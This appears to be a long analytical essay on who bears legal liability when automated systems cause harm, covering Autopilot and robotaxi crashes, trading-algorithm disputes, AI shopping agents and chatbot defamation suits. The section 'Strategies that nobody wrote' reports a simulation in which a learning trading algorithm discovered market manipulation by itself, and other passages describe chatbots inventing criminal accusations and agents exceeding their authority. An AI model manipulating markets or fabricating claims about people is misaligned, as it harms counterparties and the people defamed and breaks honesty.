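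In reply, the plaintiffs relied heavily on Tesla's marketing. In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that the car should brake for anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship". McGee did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car, so they are better evidence of what Tesla knew and promised than of why he looked down. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, thinks the marketing, together with testimony about design and warnings, is why the jury could consider punitive damages. Hanson Bridgett (2025), another law firm, reports that the judge criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking some of Musk's remarks out of context.

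Even if punitive damages are allowed, they may be too high. Florida generally caps them at three times compensatory damages, and Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement to the same effect. The two sides disagree about what to multiply. The plaintiffs start from the whole $129m, which gives a cap of $387m and leaves the award alone. Tesla starts from its own share:

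3 × $42.57m = $127.71m

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment against Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* quotes their fallback request, which is to cut punitive damages to three times the "net compensatory damages". That would leave Tesla owing $170.28m, about $72m less than now. Tesla argues that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the net compensatory damages.

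| Result on appeal | Compensatory ($m) | Punitive ($m) | Tesla pays ($m) | Share of the $129m loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | 42.57 | 200.00 | 242.57 | 188% |
| Three times Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 | 132% |
| One times Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 | 66% |
| No punitive damages | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 | 33% |
| Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The states' fallback looks like the strongest of these arguments. In *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds*, a 2023 tobacco case, the Florida Supreme Court compared punitive damages with the compensatory award after that award was reduced for the victim's share of the fault. In the Chamber of Commerce's example, a company with 1% of the blame for a $1m loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3m in punitive damages if courts used the unreduced award.

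The last column matters for deterrence. Without punitive damages, Tesla would pay a third of the loss, the same share as the robot firm whose victims traced only one accident in three. That firm stopped testing under strict liability. McGee's 67% share gives him a reason to drive better, but it gives Tesla no reason to redesign anything. The European product liability directive avoids this gap because a third party's contribution to an accident does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

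Polinsky and Shavell would ask whether Tesla had a good chance of escaping liability altogether, and some evidence suggests that it did. According to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla had earlier called the data dispute a sideshow and pointed to a pre-trial ruling that rejected the claim of bad faith.

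Few other cases will reach a jury. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over another Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) that a Model S hit a fire engine in California in 2023 at about 70 mph, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. It also reported that the judge had allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed and had found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading. The terms are confidential, so other carmakers can learn little from the settlement about what a misleading name costs.

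### A paid supervisor in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg was doing more of the driving than Autopilot does. It hit her on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel and intervene if the system failed. She was looking down, and prosecutors said she was streaming a television talent show on her phone.

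The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It also found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the crew from two operators to one. The agency named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor.

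Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser offence, endangerment, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Having a human in the car made a civil claim against Uber easier. Vasquez was an employee, so if she was careless, Uber would have been vicariously liable, and the family would not have needed to prove anything about the software. But her presence also gave prosecutors an individual to charge.

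### Can anyone supervise a machine that seldom fails?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in Vasquez's position. The human supervisor takes the blame and so protects the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* uses the Tempe crash as its main example and calls such a supervisor a "liability sponge".

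The complaint rests on evidence that people are bad at watching for rare events and get worse as the machine gets more reliable. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed for several minutes to notice a fault in the automatic throttle. If even trained pilots lose attention, a law that requires constant vigilance may require something people cannot do. Under the Hand formula, the burden of that precaution is enormous, and a designer can usually reduce the risk more easily. Htin would therefore treat a company as negligent if it gives someone a supervising job without designing it around human limits. When an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, he would presume the developer negligent unless it could show it had followed a recognised safety standard.

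Tesla replies that drivers accept the duty to watch the road. McGee testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign. He got a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel every time he switched on the steering function. Phones also distract people in ordinary cars, so his mistake was not unique to automated driving.

The reply is a good reason to hold McGee responsible. He was driving well over the speed limit that Autopilot had set, had already received several warnings, and chose to look for his phone, rather than losing concentration after hours of uneventful driving. But people may promise to pay attention without being able to do so, and the company may be better placed than the driver to know how often they fail. Tesla's records showed 23 strikeouts in three months. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, concluded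 that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and that its name encouraged them to trust it too much.

Vasquez's whole job was to watch, which makes her lapse harder to excuse, but she had no say in Uber's decisions to remove the second operator and disable the emergency braking.

A civil jury can divide the blame, as the jury in *Benavides* did when it assigned 67% to the driver and 33% to the company. A prosecutor must either charge a defendant with a complete offence or not charge them at all, and the driver is nearly always easier to convict than the company. The crumple-zone complaint, that drivers absorb blame for failures of the system, is therefore much stronger against the criminal cases than against *Benavides*.

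### Cruise and the false report

When a car has no driver, prosecutors lose the defendant who is easiest to charge. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay the regulator a $1.5m penalty. That November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise kept to the terms of the agreement.

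Both penalties were for the false report. Nobody faced a criminal charge over the dragging, and the injured woman received a settlement that press reports put at between $8m and $12m. Criminal law is much better suited to false reports than to bad manoeuvres, because employees either knew about the dragging or did not, whereas the software had no state of mind and no engineer meant the car to move off with someone underneath it.

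The $2m in penalties was small for a company of Cruise's size. The company suffered more when California suspended its permit to run driverless cars and when, in December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

### Who pays when there is no driver

Suppose the car on Card Sound Road had been a robotaxi, without McGee in it, and had run the same stop sign. In the United States, the victims' claims would depend on state law, because Congress has not passed a liability law for self-driving cars. The victims would know whom to sue, since the company that runs a robotaxi often develops its software too. They would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and proving a defect would mean paying experts to examine the software.

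William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, have proposed a simpler approach, in which courts would treat the computer as a driver with the same duty of care as a human and hold the manufacturer liable for any breach. A victim would then only have to show, for example, that the car ran a stop sign, just as she would with a human driver.

States have also had to decide who gets the traffic ticket. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the operator. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn but had nobody to fine. A California law in force since July 2026 lets officers send a notice of the violation to the manufacturer.

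Britain has separated compensation from blame. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. It makes sense for the insurer to do this, because it can afford experts and will see the same fault in many claims.

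The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the criminal side. Each self-driving car must have an authorised company that answers for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, cannot be guilty of offences such as dangerous driving while the car is driving itself. She is still responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car properly signals her to. If nobody in the car has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act requires a safety standard at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

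Two of the Act's other provisions would have mattered in the American cases. One makes it an offence for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties where death or serious injury follows. The other restricts marketing that could lead drivers to think a car can drive itself when it cannot. The protection for drivers covers only cars the government has authorised as self-driving, so someone using a Level 2 system, as McGee did, would still be the driver. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

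Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper, roughly the person who controls it and bears its running costs, strictly liable for deaths, injuries and damage that it causes. The main defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. Insurance is compulsory, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. When lawmakers adapted the Act to automated driving, they kept the keeper strictly liable and doubled the caps on that liability. For deaths and injuries in one accident, the cap is €10m if an automated system was driving and €5m otherwise. To recover more, victims must prove fault or sue the manufacturer over a defect. A 2021 law on driverless vehicles also requires a human technical supervisor, who can shut the vehicle down remotely.

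Under either the German or the British rule, people hit by a driverless car on Card Sound Road could have claimed from an insurer without proving a defect. Benavides's family sued Tesla in April 2021, and Tesla's appeal is still pending. Whether these rules make cars safer depends on who owns the cars. The keeper of a robotaxi is usually the company that runs it, so strict liability falls on someone who can improve the fleet or take it off the road. The keeper of a private car cannot rewrite its software, and the carmaker bears the cost only if insurers recover it or charge more to insure cars that crash more often.

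### Robotaxi claims so far

In a December 2024 study, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted the liability claims from 25.3 million miles of driving with nobody at the wheel. There were nine for property damage and two for injury. Based on Swiss Re's records, human drivers would be expected to generate about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. Waymo's totals were 88% lower for property damage and 92% lower for injury.

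Waymo staff helped write the study, and two injury claims, both still open at the time, are very few to draw conclusions from. The distance was also too short to estimate the risk of death, because American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles. However, Waymo's later crash data are consistent with the study's findings. Over 127 million miles to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places.

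Some of the remaining claims don't fit the pattern of a car hitting someone. In June 2025 a San Francisco cyclist sued Waymo, alleging that a passenger opened a stopped robotaxi's door into her path and that the car's system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists failed. A human taxi driver might have looked in the mirror and told the passenger to wait. Her lawyers have to persuade a court that the robotaxi should have done the same.

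## Who bears the loss when a trading algorithm goes wrong?

A trading program that goes wrong seldom injures anyone, but it can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. The law treats financial loss very differently from physical injury, so the claims that follow a car crash, negligence and product liability, usually fail here. Who bears the loss depends mostly on what the parties agreed and on the rules of the market. Criminal law applies when somebody cheated.

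### Why accident law rarely covers lost money

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer whose AI system badly underestimates Christmas demand for a best-selling product, costing it millions in sales. If the retailer has no contract with the developer of the underlying model and sues the developer in negligence, it will face the economic loss rule, under which a claimant normally cannot recover for a financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to its own property.

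An English case from 1973, *Spartan Steel v Martin*, shows how sharp the line is. Workmen carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that batch, but not the profit on four more batches that it could have melted before the power came back.

One reason for the rule is that financial losses can spread with no clear limit. A cut cable can stop work across a whole town, and a faulty model can mislead thousands of businesses at once. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Another reason is that the money one business loses often goes to another. Shoppers who found the retailer's shelves empty probably bought the product elsewhere, so society lost much less than the retailer did. If the developer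 had to pay the retailer's whole loss, the Hand formula would require more care than the harm to society justifies.

An exception applies where one party has assumed responsibility to the other. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI* describes how the taskforce applied it to AI that wrongly predicts a commodity price and leads a company into a bad trade. An adviser who gave the company that forecast may well be liable, but the developer of a general-purpose model who did not know anyone was using it to forecast prices is much less likely to be. Product liability law does not cover the company's loss, because Britain's Consumer Protection Act covers only death, injury and damage to property, and the new European directive also excludes purely financial loss.

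The remaining basis for a claim is contract. A supplier that promises a certain level of accuracy must pay if its system falls short, but a developer may exclude liability for its customer's use of the system and leave the testing to the customer. The retailer would then bear the loss.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that others could always find someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders, and the exchange's list of offers thinned out over the next six days.

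On 19 April the exchange's software calculated from this sparse list that two traders who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically closed their positions by buying ether at the best price available. The best offers came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed B2C2's software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few offers to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

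In 13 trades B2C2 sold 309.25 ether for about 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received

309.25 × 0.04 = 12.4 bitcoin

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible. Quoine relied on a statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it.

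### Whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if the seller actually knew that the buyer was mistaken about a term, such as a price with an extra zero. A court can also set the contract aside if the seller ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until they had happened.

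Four of the five judges decided that the programmer's knowledge was what mattered. B2C2's algorithm was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input and could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The four judges asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit such a mistake. They considered the period from the programming until the contract was made, so someone who discovered the fault in between and left the program running to profit from it could not plead ignorance.

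Boonen had not done this. The judges accepted that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect his firm if something unexpected happened. To know of the mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The majority also doubted that there was a mistake of the right kind, since both sides' programs had worked as designed. The two traders were wrong about whether the exchange would keep working, not about a term of the contract.

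Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He objected that the majority's test required either predicting the future or proving that every possible trade at that price would be a mistake. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2's email to Quoine early the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" was good evidence of the answer. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades because it could do so without harming anyone else.

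The majority replied that the email came after the contracts, and that traders who use algorithms have chosen to trade without a final check of the terms.

Lord Mance has the stronger argument on fairness, since B2C2 had done nothing to earn some 3,080 extra bitcoin. The majority's rule has some merit as an incentive. Quoine made the error, took six days to notice it and could have put a proper cancellation clause in its terms, so making it pay gives other exchanges a reason to be more careful. But the same rule favours a programmer who never considers who would accept an absurd price over one who does.

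Exchanges with clear powers to cancel trades are in a stronger position. The London Metal Exchange cancelled $12bn of nickel trades in March 2022 after prices soared. Macfarlanes' *LME's cancellation of nickel trades was not unlawful* reports that the High Court dismissed claims by two trading firms, Elliott and Jane Street. According to Hedgeweek, the UK Supreme Court then refused to hear Elliott's appeal, and other funds dropped claims worth more than $100m.

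### An investor who sued over the sales pitch

In Quoine's case, the two sides dealt with each other only through their software. An investor who puts money in an AI-run fund has usually dealt with a salesperson first, which gives him another kind of claim. In 2017 Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed to run an account for VWM, the investment company of the Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li Kin-kan. VWM wanted trading without human intervention, to keep out emotion and bias. An AI system called K1 was to predict the market's mood from news and social media.

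The worst day was 14 February 2018. According to Financial Advisor's *Who to take to court when a robot loses your fortune*, K1 placed an order for $1.5bn of futures on the S&P 500 share index. The index fell after bad inflation figures and triggered a stop-loss, a preset level at which the position is sold to limit the damage. It was set at 1.4%, so the expected loss was

0.014 × $1.5bn = $21m

which is close to the $20.5m that the account lost. The index recovered within hours.

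VWM stopped the trading, and Tyndaris sued it for about $3m in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses of about $23m, alleging misrepresentation, a false statement that persuades someone to make a contract. Li said that Raffaele Costa of Tyndaris had told him K1 would use deep learning to choose each day's stop-loss. Costa denied this and said he had told Li that humans would set the level.

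This approach avoids much of the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions. He had to show that Costa had said something untrue and that Li had relied on it, not why K1 had bought or that a careful manager would have sold. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, Tyndaris would then have had to prove that it had reasonable grounds for believing the statement. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), which drew on the parties' court papers, includes K1's pre-marketing testing in its list of issues. The weakness of the approach is that it covers the manager's sales claims and not the trading, so a manager who promises little can lose just as much money and owe nothing.

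The case was due for trial in 2020 and would have been the first of its kind in England. The parties settled in May 2020 (Collyer Bristow, *How has AI impacted litigation?*, 2025), so no court ruled on the issues it raised.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Sometimes the firm that made the error also bears most of the loss. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, put new code on its order-routing system but left discontinued code on one of the servers. When the market opened, that server was handling 212 customer orders, and it kept sending out orders to fill them without registering that they had already been filled. In 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares and took on several billion dollars of unwanted positions.

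Knight Capital lost more than $460m getting rid of the unwanted positions its faulty trading software had built up in 2012. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved furthest, and let the rest stand. The loss left Knight close to bankruptcy, and it survived only because investors put in $400m.

The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that an internal system at Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and that nobody acted on them. The emails were not designed as alerts, but they gave Knight a chance to stop the problem. Knight agreed to pay $12m in October 2013, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the case was the first under the market access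 rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders.

The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss, so it can't have added much to Knight's reasons for being careful. The rule matters more when a firm is risking other people's money. If Knight had collapsed, its creditors and trading partners would have borne part of the loss, which is the judgment-proof problem again. A regulator can act on missing controls before a firm collapses.

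### Intent in the instructions: *United States v. Coscia*

Knight's orders were an accident, but Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, had his programs built to mislead. In 2011 they repeatedly placed a small order that he wanted to fill and several large ones on the other side of the market. The large orders made it look as if the price was about to move. Other traders reacted, someone accepted the small order, and the programs withdrew the large ones within a fraction of a second. They then did the same in the other direction. He made about $1.4m in ten weeks.

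US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through. A jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the convictions in 2017.

Coscia argued that honest high-speed traders cancel most of their orders too. The court answered that what matters is the trader's intent when placing the order. An honest trader may cancel if conditions change, but Coscia meant his large orders never to be filled. The programmer he hired testified that they were supposed to work "like a decoy". The software also cancelled them if anyone began to fill them, which makes no sense for a trader who wants a deal. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of the large ones.

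### Strategies that nobody wrote

Suppose a firm tells a learning system only to make money, and the system discovers decoy orders for itself. This is realistic. In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta let a trading algorithm learn in a simulated market, and it found that manipulation was its best strategy, although he had not programmed it to manipulate. The order records might look just like Coscia's, but no programmer could testify that the firm had asked for decoys. The US futures regulator reads the spoofing ban as requiring something more than recklessness, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict anyone for the first day's trading.

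But a manager who sees the pattern and keeps the system running on later days has made a choice, much like someone in *Quoine* who discovers a fault and lets the program exploit it. If liability depends on intent, though, a manager who never looks at the records is safer than one who does. Rules that don't depend on intent can correct this. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders likely to give false or misleading signals, whether or not anyone meant them to, and regulators can fine firms for missing controls, as the SEC did with Knight.

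Contract law has a similar gap. The *Quoine* majority confined its answer to deterministic algorithms, and the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) expected the law to develop for a computer with "a mind of its own". But a trained neural network can give the same output for the same input every time without anyone having chosen that output, so determinism is not quite the right dividing line. Boonen had picked the price himself, which the builder of such a network has not done. Lord Mance's test would still work, because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have thought of the trade rather than on a programmer's state of mind.

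### AI agents that spend money

The same problem is beginning to arise in ordinary purchases as AI agents start to buy things for people. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, provides that two parties' electronic agents can make a binding contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The person who used the agent is therefore likely to bear the loss from a bad purchase, unless the seller knew the agent had made a mistake or the company that supplied the agent had promised it would perform better.

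Regulators have so far concentrated on supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, warned in December 2025 that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority their users intended. In Britain, Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes policymakers as increasingly concerned with how existing financial rules will work when firms let AI systems make decisions themselves. The courts have said little about who pays for an agent's bad purchase. Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, for example, was about whether Perplexity's shopping agent could enter Amazon's site at all.

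Shoppers in Britain and the European Union can already cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so someone whose AI agent orders the wrong coat can return it without arguing about whose mistake it was. The right does not cover purchases whose price moves with the financial markets, so a user whose agent buys the wrong shares bears the loss.

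## Who answers for a false statement made by a chatbot?

If a chatbot falsely says that someone committed a crime, that person may lose a job or a customer without suffering any injury or property damage. Courts usually don't compensate purely financial losses like these under negligence law, but they can under defamation law, the part of tort law that protects people's reputations. Written defamation is called libel.

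In the United States, a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about her, and was at fault in doing so. Publishing means communicating the statement to at least one person other than her, so a private email counts. She may also have to prove that the statement harmed her, although many states presume harm from the worst accusations, such as that she committed a serious crime.

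How much fault the plaintiff must prove depends on who she is. A private person usually needs to show only negligence, for example that the publisher did not check the facts properly. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, spite is irrelevant. Reckless disregard in practice means publishing despite serious doubts. The Supreme Court set this rule for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, to leave room for honest mistakes in public debate, and later extended it to public figures. Actual malice must be proved by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities.

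These rules assume a human writer. When a newspaper falsely accuses a man of embezzlement, a reporter chose the words and an editor approved them, so a court can ask what each of them knew. A chatbot generates its answer when someone asks a question, by predicting one piece of text after another, and no employee reads it first. The next person to ask may get a different answer. In *Quoine*, the Singapore judges could look at what the programmer knew because he had picked the price that his software offered. Nobody at OpenAI or Google picks a chatbot's sentences, so a claimant has to find fault in an earlier decision, such as releasing a model that produces false statements, or in a later one, such as ignoring a complaint.

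### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The first American case of this kind to reach judgment concerned the release of ChatGPT. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary wrongly included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found this suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew that ChatGPT had made it up.

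Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial, as Bar and Bench reported in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. Eric Goldman's blog explains her reasons in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

The judge held that ChatGPT's answer did not communicate a fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors, the lawsuit was more recent than ChatGPT's information, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction. She found that a reasonable reader in his position would have checked the answer, and that Riehl himself did not believe it. This reasoning depends heavily on Riehl's situation. A homeowner looking up a builder may have no reason to doubt the answer and no easy way to check it.

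On negligence, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes invent things. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every mistake however hard it had tried to prevent them.

Walters could not show actual malice either, which he needed to do as a public figure. Nobody at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters called no one to contradict him.

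Finally, Walters admitted he had suffered no loss. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and he could not rely on presumed harm without proving actual malice.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to teach much, but he points out that judging OpenAI by industry practice is a problem because OpenAI is big enough to set that practice. American courts don't have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable. In a 1932 case about tugs without working radios, Learned Hand, the judge in the *Anna C* case, wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device. A better-prepared claimant could name a precaution, estimate its cost and ask why OpenAI had not taken it.

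### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, after settling a similar case against Meta. His complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI products made about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that he had shot a man in the leg, abused an ex-wife who does not exist and been accused of raping a minor. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

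On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win. Adams (2026) notes that federal courts demand more.

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who had read the statements. He replied that his children and colleagues had, that two strangers had asked him about the accusations, and that Google's AI had generated a message saying that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Judge Adams accepted that this was enough for now. Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the statement, so Google could not use OpenAI's argument about Riehl. Adams had no evidence of what Google's disclaimers looked like or who had seen them, and she did not yet decide their effect.

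The hardest element for Starbuck to prove is actual malice. Some of his evidence is the chatbot's own statement that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, had called such allegations red herrings, because a chatbot's statements cannot count as admissions by the company that runs it. That seems right, since a chatbot does not normally have access to its makers' intentions or to other people's conversations, and it can invent facts about itself just as it can about Starbuck.

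Starbuck's repeated complaints to Google are a more promising part of his case. He complained on X in 2023 and 2024, tagging senior staff, and his letters reached Google's legal department in the summer of 2025.

The ruling left most of the new questions open. For this motion, Google accepted that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide whether it can. She also did not decide whether to apply the law of Delaware or that of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, because his fear of being attacked was a sufficient injury under either.

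### Does a complaint supply the missing knowledge?

Somebody at a company may know about a false statement by the time its chatbot repeats it, even if nobody there knew when the chatbot first produced it. Starbuck's two letters arrived before all 22 of the statements he is suing over. Adams thought it possible that the letters described the same accusations and that the responsible staff saw them and did nothing. The Volokh Conspiracy likewise suggests that Google could be liable if its executives and lawyers knew about the falsehoods and it went on publishing them. Liability would then depend on what people at the company knew, with no need to attribute knowledge to the software.

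The argument is strongest when the same falsehood reappears. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his latest complaint, filed on 14 October 2026 after a judge let part of the case proceed. Keene alleges that in May 2025 an Overview said he was serving a life sentence, that he complained within days, and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error. In June 2026, he says, another Overview again said he had a life sentence. These allegations are unproven, but if they are true, Google can hardly claim it was unaware of the problem.

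Actual malice is harder to show when a chatbot invents a new falsehood, because the test concerns the particular statement. Someone at Google who learned that a chatbot had wrongly linked Starbuck to a white supremacist would not know from this that it would later accuse him of shooting a man. If a chatbot kept inventing crimes about one person, it might still be reckless to keep running it without doing anything, but this stretches the usual meaning of "reckless".

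When the defendant is an organisation, the claimant must also show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Google objected that Starbuck's letters went to its lawyers. Adams was not convinced that the legal department falls outside the group responsible, since managing an AI product is a team effort. If courts required proof that an engineer knew of the problem, a company could protect itself by never forwarding complaints to its engineers.

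A developer also cannot delete a sentence from a model as a newspaper can delete a web page. It can block certain answers, and OpenAI has made ChatGPT refuse to discuss a few people, including the law professor Jonathan Turley, whom the chatbot had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Blocking a name also hides true information and affects anyone else who shares it. A company that tried and failed to stop such an accusation may have been careless but would be hard to call reckless. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have solved the problem, but Adams found no rule requiring this.

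Complaints can also be dishonest. A fraudster might demand that a company suppress true reports about him, and a company liable for ignoring complaints has good reason to give in. A federal appeals court relied on this danger in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) when it refused to make internet companies liable for users' posts even after receiving complaints about them. The danger is smaller with AI summaries, because the company can compare the complaint with the pages its system cited.

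So a company can be at fault if someone complains about a false accusation, the company makes no serious attempt to prevent it from recurring, and the chatbot repeats substantially the same accusation. But a public figure, at least, still gets no compensation for what the chatbot wrote before the complaint. And many victims will never complain, because they cannot see what a chatbot tells other people in private.

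### Wolf River Electric's cancelled contracts

Sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, noticed an unusual number of cancellations and asked customers why, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). The customers had read in Google's search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River's complaint, *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025), quotes an AI Overview that accused the company of "misleading customers about cost savings" and tricking homeowners into contracts with hidden fees.

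The company has two advantages over Walters and Starbuck. It is probably not a public figure, as Futurism's *Pants on Fire* notes, so proving negligence may be enough. It can also point to particular customers, one of whom cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even though the chief executive had assured the customer that the claims were false.

Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7m, and later estimated its total damages at between $110m and $210m. At $150,000 each, the first figure is equivalent to

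$24.7m ÷ $150,000 ≈ 165 contracts

and it would take many more if the company counted only lost profit, which is the usual measure of such a loss. A jury will want to know how many of those customers cancelled because of Google.

Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the deadline, so a federal judge sent it back to the Minnesota state courts in January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). No ruling on whether Google is liable has been reported yet.

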